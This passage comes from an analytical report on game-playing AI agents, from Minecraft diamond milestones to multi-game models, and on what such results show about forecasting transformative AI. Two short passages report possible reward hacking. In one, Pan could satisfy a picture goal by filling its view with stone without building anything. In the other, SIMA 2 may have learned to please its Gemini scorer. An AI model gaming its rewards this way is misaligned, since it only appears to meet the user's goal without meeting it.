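so a reward that is $\tau$ steps away counts for $0.997^{\tau}$ of its full value. At twenty steps a second, a point that is one minute away counts for less than 3% ($0.997^{1200} \approx 0.027$). A diamond twenty minutes away counts for practically nothing, so an agent with no other reward would have no reason to chop its first log.

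DreamerV3 therefore relied on smaller rewards along the way. As in the MineRL contest, the agent earned rewards for 12 items, from the first log to the diamond. It got one point the first time it obtained each item in an episode. These rewards helped less than VPT's, which gave an eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs. DreamerV3 got nothing for a second log, so it had to learn for itself that it needed more than one.

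Ten DreamerV3 agents trained for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. None of the three older algorithms tested for comparison found any, though some got as far as the iron pickaxe. Each DreamerV3 agent trained on a single GPU for nine days, while VPT's imitation stage alone had used 720 GPUs for about nine days.

Dreamer played 64 copies of the game at once, and a full training run contained about 1,400 hours of play, or 58 days. Scientific American reported that Dreamer took around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, which understates how much it played because the copies ran in parallel.

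At the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. This is consistent with all ten succeeding at least once, because episodes lasted at most 30 minutes, so each run contained at least about 2,800 of them. Experienced players usually find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes.

DreamerV3 also played an easier version of the game than VPT did. It could craft an item with one command, and it received a list of what it was carrying. The researchers also made blocks break faster. The first log is so hard to get by chance because the agent must hold the attack button for long enough, and DreamerV3 did not have to solve this problem. Hafner and colleagues said they made the change because an agent that picks its actions partly at random struggles to keep a key pressed, and that they were following earlier work.

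Online critics objected that holding down a button is the most basic action in the game, and that most of the achievement was in designing the rewards and the environment. Others replied that working out the order of the steps is the important part. The critics seem right about real work. Researchers can change the rules of a game when an action is too hard to discover, but they can't do that for a kitchen or an accounting program. An agent there would need to learn basic actions some other way, and recordings of people are an obvious source.

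The breadth of DreamerV3's results is more impressive than the diamond. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard computer scientist, told Scientific American that training one algorithm to do well on such varied tasks is "a notoriously hard problem and the results are fantastic". But the researchers trained a new agent from scratch for each task, so the results are evidence that one learning method works across many tasks, not that an agent can use what it learned in Minecraft to play Atari games.

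Two more results are relevant to forecasting. Larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less practice when tested on two other tasks, whereas VPT's larger models had seemed to play worse before fine-tuning. The researchers also found that DreamerV3 learned mostly from reconstructing the screen image and much less from predicting rewards, so they suggested that a later version could start by learning from ordinary video.

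### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues released in September 2025, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that OpenAI had published with VPT. It never practised in the game, even though games make trial and error easy. A half-trained robot can't safely learn by trial and error, so the researchers regard learning from recordings as closer to what robotics needs.

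Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the recordings. Given the frames so far and the player's action, it generated the next frame.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict what players did during 20 kinds of task, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. It also learned to predict when a task was complete, using a log of in-game events that came with the recordings.
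3. The agent practised inside the world model. Each practice session started from a moment in the recordings, and the model then generated everything that followed, including the reward. As with VPT, the training penalised the agent for drifting too far from human behaviour.

The world model has to be accurate for this to work, because an agent that practises in an inaccurate version of Minecraft learns behaviour that doesn't work in the real game. To test the model's accuracy, the researchers had a person try 16 tasks inside its predictions, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft world model tested. This was partly because Oasis tended to add large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks.

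Dreamer 4's predictions stay consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent practising inside the model can therefore learn to swing a pickaxe, but probably can't learn to find its way back to a cave it left a minute ago.

#### How much of the video needed action labels

The researchers also trained world models on all 2,541 hours of video while hiding most of the action labels. They used two measures of how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, one comparing individual pixels and the other comparing image structure. The scores below run from 0%, for a model trained without labels, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them.

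| Hours with action labels | Pixel accuracy | Structural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

So labels for about 4% of the video were nearly enough. VPT's inverse dynamics model had also needed only about 100 hours of labelled play, so two quite different methods needed labels for only a small part of their training data.

A related experiment tested whether the effect of an action carries over to unfamiliar scenes. Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether, a red underworld full of lava, and the End, a dark place with yellow ground and black towers. The model received action labels only for the ordinary world and unlabelled video of the other two. It achieved 76% of the pixel accuracy and 80% of the structural accuracy in those dimensions. This is real transfer, though within one game whose controls work the same way everywhere.

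Both experiments measured how well the world model predicted, not how well an agent played. The agent that found diamonds had action labels for all of its recordings, so its success doesn't show that an agent can find diamonds with 4% of the labels.

#### How far the agent got

The researchers gave each agent 1,000 attempts of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with no items. They compared Dreamer 4 with a version of OpenAI's VPT model that had been fine-tuned on early-game video but not trained with reinforcement learning. They also trained one behaviour cloning model from scratch and another from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each agent obtained each item.

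| Item | Dreamer 4 | Dreamer 4 before practice | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
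| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(VPT sometimes got cobblestone without a pickaxe, for example when an exploding monster blew up some rock.)

Practice inside the world model made little difference to the early items, which the agent could already get by copying people. It helped much more with the later ones, raising the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. Practice also made the agent faster. The agent found a diamond in only seven of the 1,000 attempts, about one in 40 of those in which it made an iron pickaxe. When it did find one, it took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced player takes.

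Even before practice, a model that had learned to predict Minecraft video did better than Gemma 3, which had learned from far more data about the world in general. This is some evidence that predicting video teaches a model how to act.

Dreamer 4's lead over VPT is less informative than it looks. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. VPT trained on the roughly 70,000 hours that were clean enough, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. They also left out of the comparison the version of VPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on recordings of people building houses, and that version did make stone tools.

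The recordings and the instructions also explain much of the difference. A plain behaviour cloning model trained directly on relevant contractor recordings made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of attempts without instructions about what to do next. VPT, which was trained on far more video but with inferred action labels, had a success rate of zero. Giving the plain model a list of tasks raised its success rate to 86.5%.

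That list had 25 entries, starting with mining ten logs, making 20 planks, and crafting and placing a crafting table. It continued up to the iron pickaxe and ended with mining diamonds for the rest of the hour. Before practice, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of attempts with the list and 0.1% without it. Hafner and colleagues leave finding such intermediate goals automatically to future work. Dreamer 4 therefore learned from recordings how to carry out each step, but people still supplied the plan, as they had for VPT.

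### Pan: goals as pictures

Pantograph tried to remove the need for a separate reward or task list for each goal. Its *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes a picture as its goal. For example, given a picture of a cobblestone wall longer than the one in front of the player, Pan tries to make its screen look like the picture. According to Alex, Pantograph trained Pan on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT learned from.

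#### Hindsight relabelling

Online video doesn't include rewards and rarely shows what the player was trying to do. Hindsight relabelling supplies a goal by treating later events in a video as the aim of the earlier actions.

Suppose a player spends a minute building a dirt tower to look for a village, then slips and falls into a ravine. Five seconds in, the tower is one block high, and at 30 seconds it is six. Training can use the 30-second frame as the goal for the five-second frame, which makes the footage between them an example of successfully building a tower. If it instead uses the last frame, from the bottom of the ravine, the same footage becomes an example of successfully getting into a ravine, even though the player was trying to find a village.

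At twenty frames a second, this one-minute clip has 1,200 frames and so $1{,}200 \times 1{,}199 / 2 = 719{,}400$ pairs of an earlier and a later frame. A model learns very little from most of them, because the two frames are nearly the same or the second follows in an obvious way, but nobody has to pick out the useful pairs. Alex compares this to predicting the next word of a text, where many predictions are easy but enough are hard for the model to keep learning.

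#### A value function without action labels

A model can use such pairs to learn a value function, which estimates roughly how likely the player is to reach a goal from the current frame. Pantograph mentions several ways to do this, of which contrastive learning is the easiest to illustrate.

Take the frame with the one-block tower, $o$. Half the time, pair it with a goal frame $g$ from later in the same video, and half the time with a frame from some other video. Then train a model to estimate the probability, $D$, that the two frames belong together. If its estimates are accurate,

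$$\frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{p(g \mid o)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g \mid o)$ is how often $g$ comes after $o$, and $p(g)$ is how often $g$ comes up as a goal in general. If the model gives 0.9 to the pair of the one-block and six-block towers, the six-block tower is nine times as likely to follow from this frame as from a typical one. The calculation uses only frames, so it doesn't matter that nobody recorded the player's keys.

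A value function rates situations but doesn't determine which key to press, so Pantograph's method adds a smaller set of recordings with action labels, from which the agent learns what its controls do. If placing a block leads to a frame with a higher value than turning away does, the agent places the block. It needs to choose only its next action, because the value already accounts for later steps.

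A skilled player is more likely than a beginner to finish the tower, so Pantograph has the model infer the player's habits and skill level from the earlier part of the video.

Another difficulty is that the value function learns what tends to follow what on the screen, whether or not the player caused it. Night falls in Minecraft whatever the player does, so if the goal picture has a dark sky, standing still until evening could look like progress.

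#### What Pan can do, and where it fails

Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, get through obstacle courses and build simple structures to match a picture. Pantograph's test goals included filling a gap in a village wall, harvesting and replanting crops, and adding a wooden floor when the player starts with an axe. The developers made many of the test environments after they finished training Pan. Alex contrasts Pan with Dreamer, which needs a hand-written reward for each new task.

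Pan had not seen these goal images before, but its 500,000 hours of training video must include many people extending walls and harvesting crops. Its success mostly shows that it can find the right behaviour among those it has seen and use it in a new place. VPT could barely do that when OpenAI gave it instructions in words.

Pantograph lists reward hacking, where a model technically meets its goal without doing what the user wanted, among its results. Picture goals seem especially prone to this because they specify only what should be on the screen. For example, if the goal is a picture of a long stone wall, a model could walk up to a cliff until grey stone fills the right part of the view.

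Alex also calls Pan "a lot less consistent" than the hand-written characters in ordinary games, though he says its behaviour can be more varied. He compares it to GPT-3, which was general but hard to steer. Pan doesn't understand language, and Alex doubted it could handle the custom menus that some Minecraft servers use. Pantograph says in a footnote that Pan "can only act within the one game", and plans larger models for a wider range of environments.

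Pictures are an awkward way to set goals for work outside games. For example, someone who had a picture of their finished tax return wouldn't need a model to complete it. Pantograph intends to add language, which would help, and in principle any description of what happens later in a video could replace the picture. Until then, Pan is good evidence that a model can learn to pursue many goals from unlabelled video, but weak evidence that it can pursue the goals employers would pay for.

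### What a diamond tells an observer

At least four agents have now found diamonds, under very different conditions:

| Agent | What it learned from | Controls | Help with the steps | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome's agent (2021) | 2.5 billion frames of practice | 20 ready-made actions | Detailed rewards | 15 minutes | 21% |
| VPT (2022) | 70,000 hours of online video, then over 25 years of practice | Mouse and keyboard | Rewards for each item | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
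| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1,400 hours of practice | One-command crafting and faster block breaking | A point for each of 12 items | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours of labelled recordings | Mouse and keyboard | A list of 25 tasks | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

The much lower success rates after 2022 don't show that AI became worse at Minecraft. The later researchers were attempting something harder, by doing without recordings or without practice. An observer can learn little from these results without knowing those conditions, which a headline about a diamond leaves out.

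A first success also depends heavily on the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ finds at least one diamond in $n$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At DreamerV3's final success rate of 0.4%, a thousand attempts give a 98% chance. An agent with a tenth of that success rate would still have a 33% chance. A developer with enough computing power can therefore reach the milestone with an agent that nearly always fails.

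A milestone is also weaker evidence about transformative AI when there are several ways to reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four independent routes to a diamond, and that each has a 60% chance of working by a certain date if transformative AI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't. Success by one particular route has a likelihood ratio of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. But the chance that at least one of the four works is $1-0.4^4$, or 97%, if transformative AI is near, and $1-0.6^4$, or 87%, if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for "AI finds a diamond" is therefore only about 1.1, which is very weak evidence that transformative AI is near.

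An observer could avoid this by specifying the test conditions in advance, including the controls, rewards, amount of practice and success rate. A demanding test might require an agent to find diamonds in half its attempts, using a mouse and keyboard, after learning only from video and without a list of steps. None of these agents comes close to passing such a test, and success would be much better evidence that models can learn long tasks by watching people.

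But a precise milestone can also exclude progress that turns out to be important. None of the four agents in the table kept to the strict limits of the 2019 MineRL contest, so anyone waiting for a diamond under those limits would have missed all four.

The next big target in Minecraft shows the same problem. In April 2025 Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, told Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, was an even bigger target for AI. Eighteen months later, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported that four agents had done it on the Easy setting. The agents ran on a general-purpose Google model that wasn't built for Minecraft. They planned the work themselves and wrote 2,783 programs to control their players through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. They had iron tools after 14 minutes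 and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

These agents used commands in code, so their success is weak evidence about whether a model can learn to use a mouse and keyboard from video. It is much better evidence of long-term planning than any of the diamond results, because nobody gave the agents a list of steps. The stages that Faldor and colleagues tracked, from bare hands to the dragon, don't include finding a diamond, which players don't need in order to finish the game.

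## NitroGen, Game-TARS and SIMA 2: one model for many games

An AI that plays only Minecraft may have learned little that is useful anywhere else. Kaneko (2026) reported on a study in which 1,600 hours of Minecraft training didn't make an AI better at other games (*なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*). A model that plays many games would be a more promising sign, since it couldn't rely on one game's recipes and menus. If it could play any new game as well as a person new to that game, its abilities would have to be fairly general.

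ByteDance's Game-TARS, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 and NVIDIA's NitroGen, all released between October 2025 and January 2026, were attempts to build one model that plays many games. They provide good evidence that training on some games helps with others. But their developers used "unseen" to mean quite different things, and most of the test tasks were short. A newer system, from December 2026, finishes whole games.

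### NitroGen: reading the controller

VPT needed an inverse dynamics model to infer players' actions, but some online videos show them. Many speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, use software that displays a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up as they press it. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, collected 71,000 hours of these videos from 818 creators and extracted the actions in three steps:

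1. A program compared 25 frames of each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers, to find where the controller was on the screen.
2. A neural network inferred from pairs of consecutive frames which buttons were down and where the joysticks pointed. To train it, the researchers pasted controllers with random buttons pressed onto game footage, which gave them eight million frames with known answers.
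3. The researchers kept only stretches in which the player was doing something at least half the time, because a model trained on all the footage was too often idle, like early versions of VPT. This left about 40,000 hours.

NitroGen also covered up the controller in the training videos so that the model couldn't learn to read the buttons instead of the game. In a test on six games with known inputs, its method for inferring inputs from video got 96% of button states right and explained 84% of the variation in joystick positions.

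The 40,000 hours cover more than 1,000 games, but very unevenly. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and make up more than a third of the total, while over 200 games have less than an hour each. Action role-playing games and platformers account for more than half of the footage. Strategy games, which need more planning and which people mostly play with a keyboard, are scarce.

NitroGen has about half a billion weights, like the largest VPT model. It receives a single frame and outputs the next 16 actions. To do this, it starts from random numbers and turns them into button and joystick values in 16 small steps. In training, the researchers mixed a player's real actions $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

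$$a_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,a,$$

where $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real actions). The model learned to predict $a-\epsilon$, which is the direction from the noise to the actions. Like VPT's choice among whole button combinations, this method keeps the model from blending different players' actions.

Giving NitroGen more past frames didn't help, so it gets only the current frame and has no memory of what happened a moment ago. Magne and colleagues say it can't plan far ahead or follow instructions in words.

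NitroGen's benchmark has 30 tasks in ten games, such as beating a boss or reaching a particular place. Each task takes from a few seconds to a few minutes, and the game freezes while the model computes its next actions. Human judges decide whether the model succeeded. Without fine-tuning, NitroGen's average success rate ranged from about 38% to 62%, depending on the kind of game and task. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in games with fixed levels, so it hadn't just memorised the levels. But it may have trained on video of these same games.

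#### What a 52% improvement means

For a stricter test, the researchers trained NitroGen again with one game left out. They fine-tuned it on recordings of that game and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained only on those recordings. They reported a relative improvement of up to 52% on "unseen games".

A relative improvement is the gain divided by the starting rate, so its size in practice depends on where it starts. If a model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a 52% improvement takes it to about 15. If it succeeds in 60, the same improvement takes it to about 91. In NitroGen's case, the success rate rose from 48.3% to 73.3%:

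$$\frac{73.3-48.3}{48.3} \approx 0.52.$$

That is 25 more successes in every 100 attempts, which is a lot. It was also the largest of the gains that Magne and colleagues reported:

| Game left out | Tasks | Hours of recordings of that game | Success without other games | Success with other games | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D action role-playing game | Combat | 30 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
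| 3D action role-playing game | Navigation | 30 | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Specific to the game | 30 | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |
| Dungeon game seen from above | Average | 60 | 48.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Dungeon game seen from above | Average | 120 | 57.8% | 65.6% | 13% |
| Dungeon game seen from above | Average | 240 | 76.0% | 81.0% | 7% |

Training on other games helped most with fighting, which is similar in many games, and hardly helped with anything specific to the new game.

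Results from the dungeon game also give a rough estimate of how much training on other games helps. A model trained only on the dungeon game improved from 48.1% to 57.8% as its recordings increased from 60 hours to 120, so it would probably have reached 53.0% at about 90 hours. NitroGen reached 53.0% with 60 hours, so training on roughly 40,000 hours of other games saved about 30 hours of recordings of this one. The researchers suspect the benefit was small because few of the training games resembled the dungeon game.

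The paper doesn't report how well the model played either game before training on recordings of it. The model had 30 hours of someone else's button presses to learn from, which a person buying a new game doesn't have. The test therefore measures how quickly a model can learn a game from recordings, and gives little evidence of how it would cope with a game it had never encountered.

### Game-TARS: the same three actions everywhere

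ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built Game-TARS on a model it had already trained on text and images. The agent has three basic actions: moving the mouse by some distance, clicking a mouse button and pressing keys (*Game-TARS*, 2025). These work in a shooting game, a web browser or a spreadsheet, so ByteDance could train one model on all of them.

The main stage of training used 526 billion tokens, which are small pieces of text or image. About 230 billion came from games, including over 20,000 hours of play. Another 200 billion came from general images and text, and about 20 billion from AI agents doing programming, research and other computer work. For part of the game data, ByteDance asked players to say what they were thinking at least three times a minute, so the model could learn to reason in words at important moments.

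More than 90% of the actions in the recordings simply repeat the one before. A model can therefore predict players' actions quite well by always carrying on with what it was doing, which is a bad way to play. ByteDance's solution was to make each repeat count half as much in training as the one before it,

$$\omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t-1},$$

where $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row with the same action. If a player walks forward for four steps, those steps count for 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛.

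With this change, the model's overall accuracy at predicting players' actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on changes of action rose from 12% to 39%, and it completed more tasks. As with VPT, a forecaster who tracked only overall accuracy would have been misled.

ByteDance also randomly reassigned the keys during training and described in words what each one did. For instance, X might mean "move forward" instead of the usual W. The model therefore had to rely on the descriptions, as it would in a new game.

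#### Results in Minecraft

The researchers tested Game-TARS on more than 800 short Minecraft tasks with written instructions. Each task can be completed within 600 steps, or about 30 to 60 seconds of play. The table shows average success rates.

| Agent | Exploring and gathering | Crafting and menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| DreamerV3 | 3.0% | Not tested | 3.1% |
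| OpenHA, an earlier Minecraft agent | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, an earlier computer-using agent | 42.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Game-TARS, a version with only game data added | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% |
| Game-TARS | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% |

VPT and DreamerV3 do badly here partly because neither was built to follow written instructions. The comparison with OpenHA and UI-TARS-1.5 is fairer, and Game-TARS still beats both by a wide margin.

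A ByteDance experiment gives the best evidence from the three projects that more varied training data helps. After ByteDance added 200 billion tokens from other games, the model's success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. It rose to 72% after they added general images and text, along with other computer work. Some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than the variety. Minecraft was also in the training data throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on other games helps with an unfamiliar one.

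#### Results in new games

The researchers tested Game-TARS on four games outside its training data, taken from a website of free browser games: a race, a jumping game, an endless run and a flying game. They gave the model the basic rules and controls, then compared its best score from at least five runs with the best score from at least four people who were new to the game. Game-TARS beat the best human score in the jumping and flying games and came close to it in the other two.

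Both sides had only 20 seconds in the jumping game and the endless run, barely enough for a person to get used to the controls. The game also paused while the model computed, which removes most of the difficulty of a reflex game. These results suggest that Game-TARS can use unfamiliar controls straight away, but they don't show whether it could learn a new game over an evening, as people do.

In the shooting game Doom, Game-TARS scored higher than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost every map tested. The other three were leading general models in 2025, but nobody had trained them specifically to press keys in a fast game, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger models.

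### SIMA 2: Gemini with a keyboard and mouse

Google DeepMind's first SIMA agent, from 2024, could follow short instructions such as "go to the campfire" in several 3D games. DeepMind built the successor on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of its general model. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how this agent receives an instruction and recent frames and writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

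Most of SIMA 2's gameplay data came from paid players in seven commercial games and three research environments. Some players worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other playing, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. Gemini Pro, a larger model, wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small number of the recordings. Google DeepMind also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the agent would keep its general abilities, then added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

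In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and nearly as often as experienced players. Its language training also let it interpret instructions that the gameplay data didn't cover. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red one. It could also follow instructions in French or Chinese, although all the gameplay data was in English.

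#### Games it had not trained on

SIMA 2's gameplay training excluded Minecraft and ASKA, a game in which the player builds a Viking village. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA.

This doesn't mean it succeeded in 52% of its attempts. Each kind of task had 15 different starting situations. If one success is enough, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 79% chance ($1-0.9^{15}$) of completing a given kind of task at least once.

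People with general gaming experience who had never played ASKA or Minecraft succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The researchers concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a person new to the game. They warned against overinterpreting the comparison, because people mostly failed by running out of time, while SIMA 2 failed by searching badly.

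The larger problem is that people didn't stay beginners. The researchers found that a player could learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, so they counted only first attempts. That is reasonable for comparing beginners, but it leaves out how fast people learn, which is their main advantage over the agent.

#### Learning without recordings

SIMA 2 can also improve at a new game by practising. Gemini proposes a task that looks possible from the current situation, SIMA 2 attempts it, and Gemini scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as a success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

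SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours. Gemini gave the scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what Gemini rewards. But an agent trained this way also got much further in the game itself than the original SIMA 2. It built a shelter within an hour, though a person was telling it what to do next.

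This weakens the objection that models can learn only from activities that people have recorded many times. The agent still needs somewhere to practise where failure does little harm. Google DeepMind tried to provide this with Genie 3, a world model that generates realistic scenes, and found that practice in generated cities also improved most results in generated countryside. The tasks there mostly involved finding the way to an object.

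### What counts as unseen

| System | What was "unseen" | What the model had beforehand | Length of the tasks | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | One game left out of the main training | At least 30 hours of recordings of it | Seconds to minutes | None reported |
| Game-TARS | Browser games, Doom and a simple 3D simulator | Instructions and controls in words | 20 seconds in two browser games | Beginners' best scores |
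| SIMA 2 | ASKA and Minecraft | Gemini's general knowledge | Mostly short, single tasks | Beginners' first attempts |

Minecraft isn't entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini had learned about the game from the internet. ASKA is a better test, since it only became available in June 2024 and there is much less about it online.

Other researchers divide "unseen" into degrees. *Odysseus* (2026) trains an agent on five levels of *Super Mario Land*, then tests it in new situations, on new levels and finally in a different game, *Super Mario Bros.* Even that game is closely related to the one it trained on. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that improved after reinforcement learning, with its success rate rising from 34.4% to 80.0% on one unfamiliar side quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% on another. The survey classes this as success at new tasks in a familiar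 game, though a headline might report it only as "generalisation".

#### How much comes from language

Without gameplay training, general models could barely play SIMA 2's training games. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. But once a model has learned the controls, its knowledge from text and images seems to account for much of its success in new games.

The clearest evidence comes from *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), which trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, on 150 hours of script-generated play in Minecraft and Roblox and no human play. It did better than models trained on thousands of hours of human play, including on a set of games it had never trained on. *Player-1* (2026) similarly reports that practice on synthetic experience improved an agent's play in Doom and in commercial games outside its training.

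Reasoning in words doesn't always help. When ByteDance made Game-TARS reason at every step, its score in the number puzzle 2048 rose from 445 to 986, but its score in Doom fell from 13.2 to 7.2.

These results weaken the case for using gameplay video as a separate source of warning. If 150 hours of scripted play is enough for a language model to do well in new games, then performance across many games mostly measures progress in general models, which forecasters can measure more directly.

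### The best system in December 2026

In November 2026, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ZETA* that sustained play in big-budget games "remains challenging". On 1 December, another team reported in *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) that an agent had completed the main stories of two such games, *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23, using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. An average player takes about 27.3 hours to finish *Cyberpunk 2077*, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

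Lumine 2 learned from over 10,000 hours of play in 134 games, about a quarter of the hours NitroGen used. It is built on another small Qwen model, with 9 billion weights, and keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds and a sparser one of the last several minutes. Unlike NitroGen and Game-TARS in their tests, it plays in real time without pausing the game, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card.

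This is a large advance over tasks that last 20 seconds, but it is less clear how much of the advance is in the range of games the model can play. Lumine 2 had trained on *Cyberpunk 2077*. It also finished the story of an expansion, *Phantom Liberty*, that it had never seen, but an expansion adds new places and missions while keeping the same controls, menus and style of fighting. Lumine 2 also made hours of progress in games it hadn't trained on, including *Phantom Blade Zero* and *Honkai: Star Rail*, though *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the makers of *Genshin Impact*, which Lumine 2 also plays well.

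Story games also usually show the player where to go next, often with a marker on the screen, so the game supplies much of the plan, as the developers did for VPT and Dreamer 4. Kaneko (2026) noted that Lumine 2 performs better in some games than in others and can be quite clumsy (*『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*).

According to Zou, operating the controls is no longer the main difficulty. Lumine 2 repeatedly fails because it has weak memory and weak in-context learning, the ability to learn during play without further training. This fits Google DeepMind's view. In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton listed memory, continual learning and planning over weeks or months among the abilities that frontier AI still needs. They described plans to study these abilities in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game with a player-run economy.

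### Whether breadth can be a threshold

Someone could set a threshold for breadth in advance, but it shouldn't be a number of games. NitroGen's developers trained it on data from more than 1,000 games but tested it on ten. Developers can also choose games that suit their model, and an average score can hide complete failures. An agent that scores twice as high as people in five reaction games and zero in five planning games would match people on average.

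A better threshold would specify the conditions. For example:

- Independent testers choose ten games of different kinds, including strategy and puzzle games, that came out after the model's training ended.
- The model gets what a new player gets, which is the screen, the controls and the game's own instructions. It plays in real time, with no recordings of the game and no human help.
- It plays each game for 20 hours, and passes if it gets at least as far as the median first-time player in eight of the ten.

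None of these systems has taken such a test, though Lumine 2 probably comes closest. Researchers are already building some of what the test would need. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), for example, offers a way to score play over different lengths of time, with data from 21 big-budget games. Testers would have to keep choosing new games, because a game stops being new once developers can train on recordings of it.

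Twenty hours is long enough for people to become good at a game, so a model would have to learn as it played. That would make passing the test more informative than obtaining a diamond in Minecraft. New employees also have to learn on the job, and an AI that can't do this will struggle with many of the jobs in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

Passing this test would still be much weaker evidence than success at paid work, since most jobs lack a game's tutorials and quick feedback. An agent on one gaming graphics card can finish *Cyberpunk 2077*, which also suggests that playing games well takes much less than running a large part of the economy. Developers might therefore pass this test even if transformative AI were not near.

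There may also be little time to agree on what should happen if a model passes the test. Less than a month after Lu and colleagues described sustained play as a challenge, there was a system that could finish the games.

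## General Intuition: from game clips to robots

Every system so far except Standard Intelligence's car has acted only on a screen. Many of the jobs in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI involve moving around or handling things, so a model that learned from games and then worked in the physical world would be much better evidence than a model that finished one more game.

The start-up General Intuition trained a model on gameplay and then on eight minutes of robot data, after which the model controlled a four-legged robot. This looks like a promising first step, but the company does not appear to have published a comparison with a model trained on the same robot data without the games, so outsiders can't tell how much the games contributed.

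### Clips with the actions attached

General Intuition gets its data from a sister company, Medal, where players upload clips of their games. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track for three billion clips a year. If the average clip lasted 30 seconds, that would be 25 million hours a year, about 350 times as much video as VPT was trained on.

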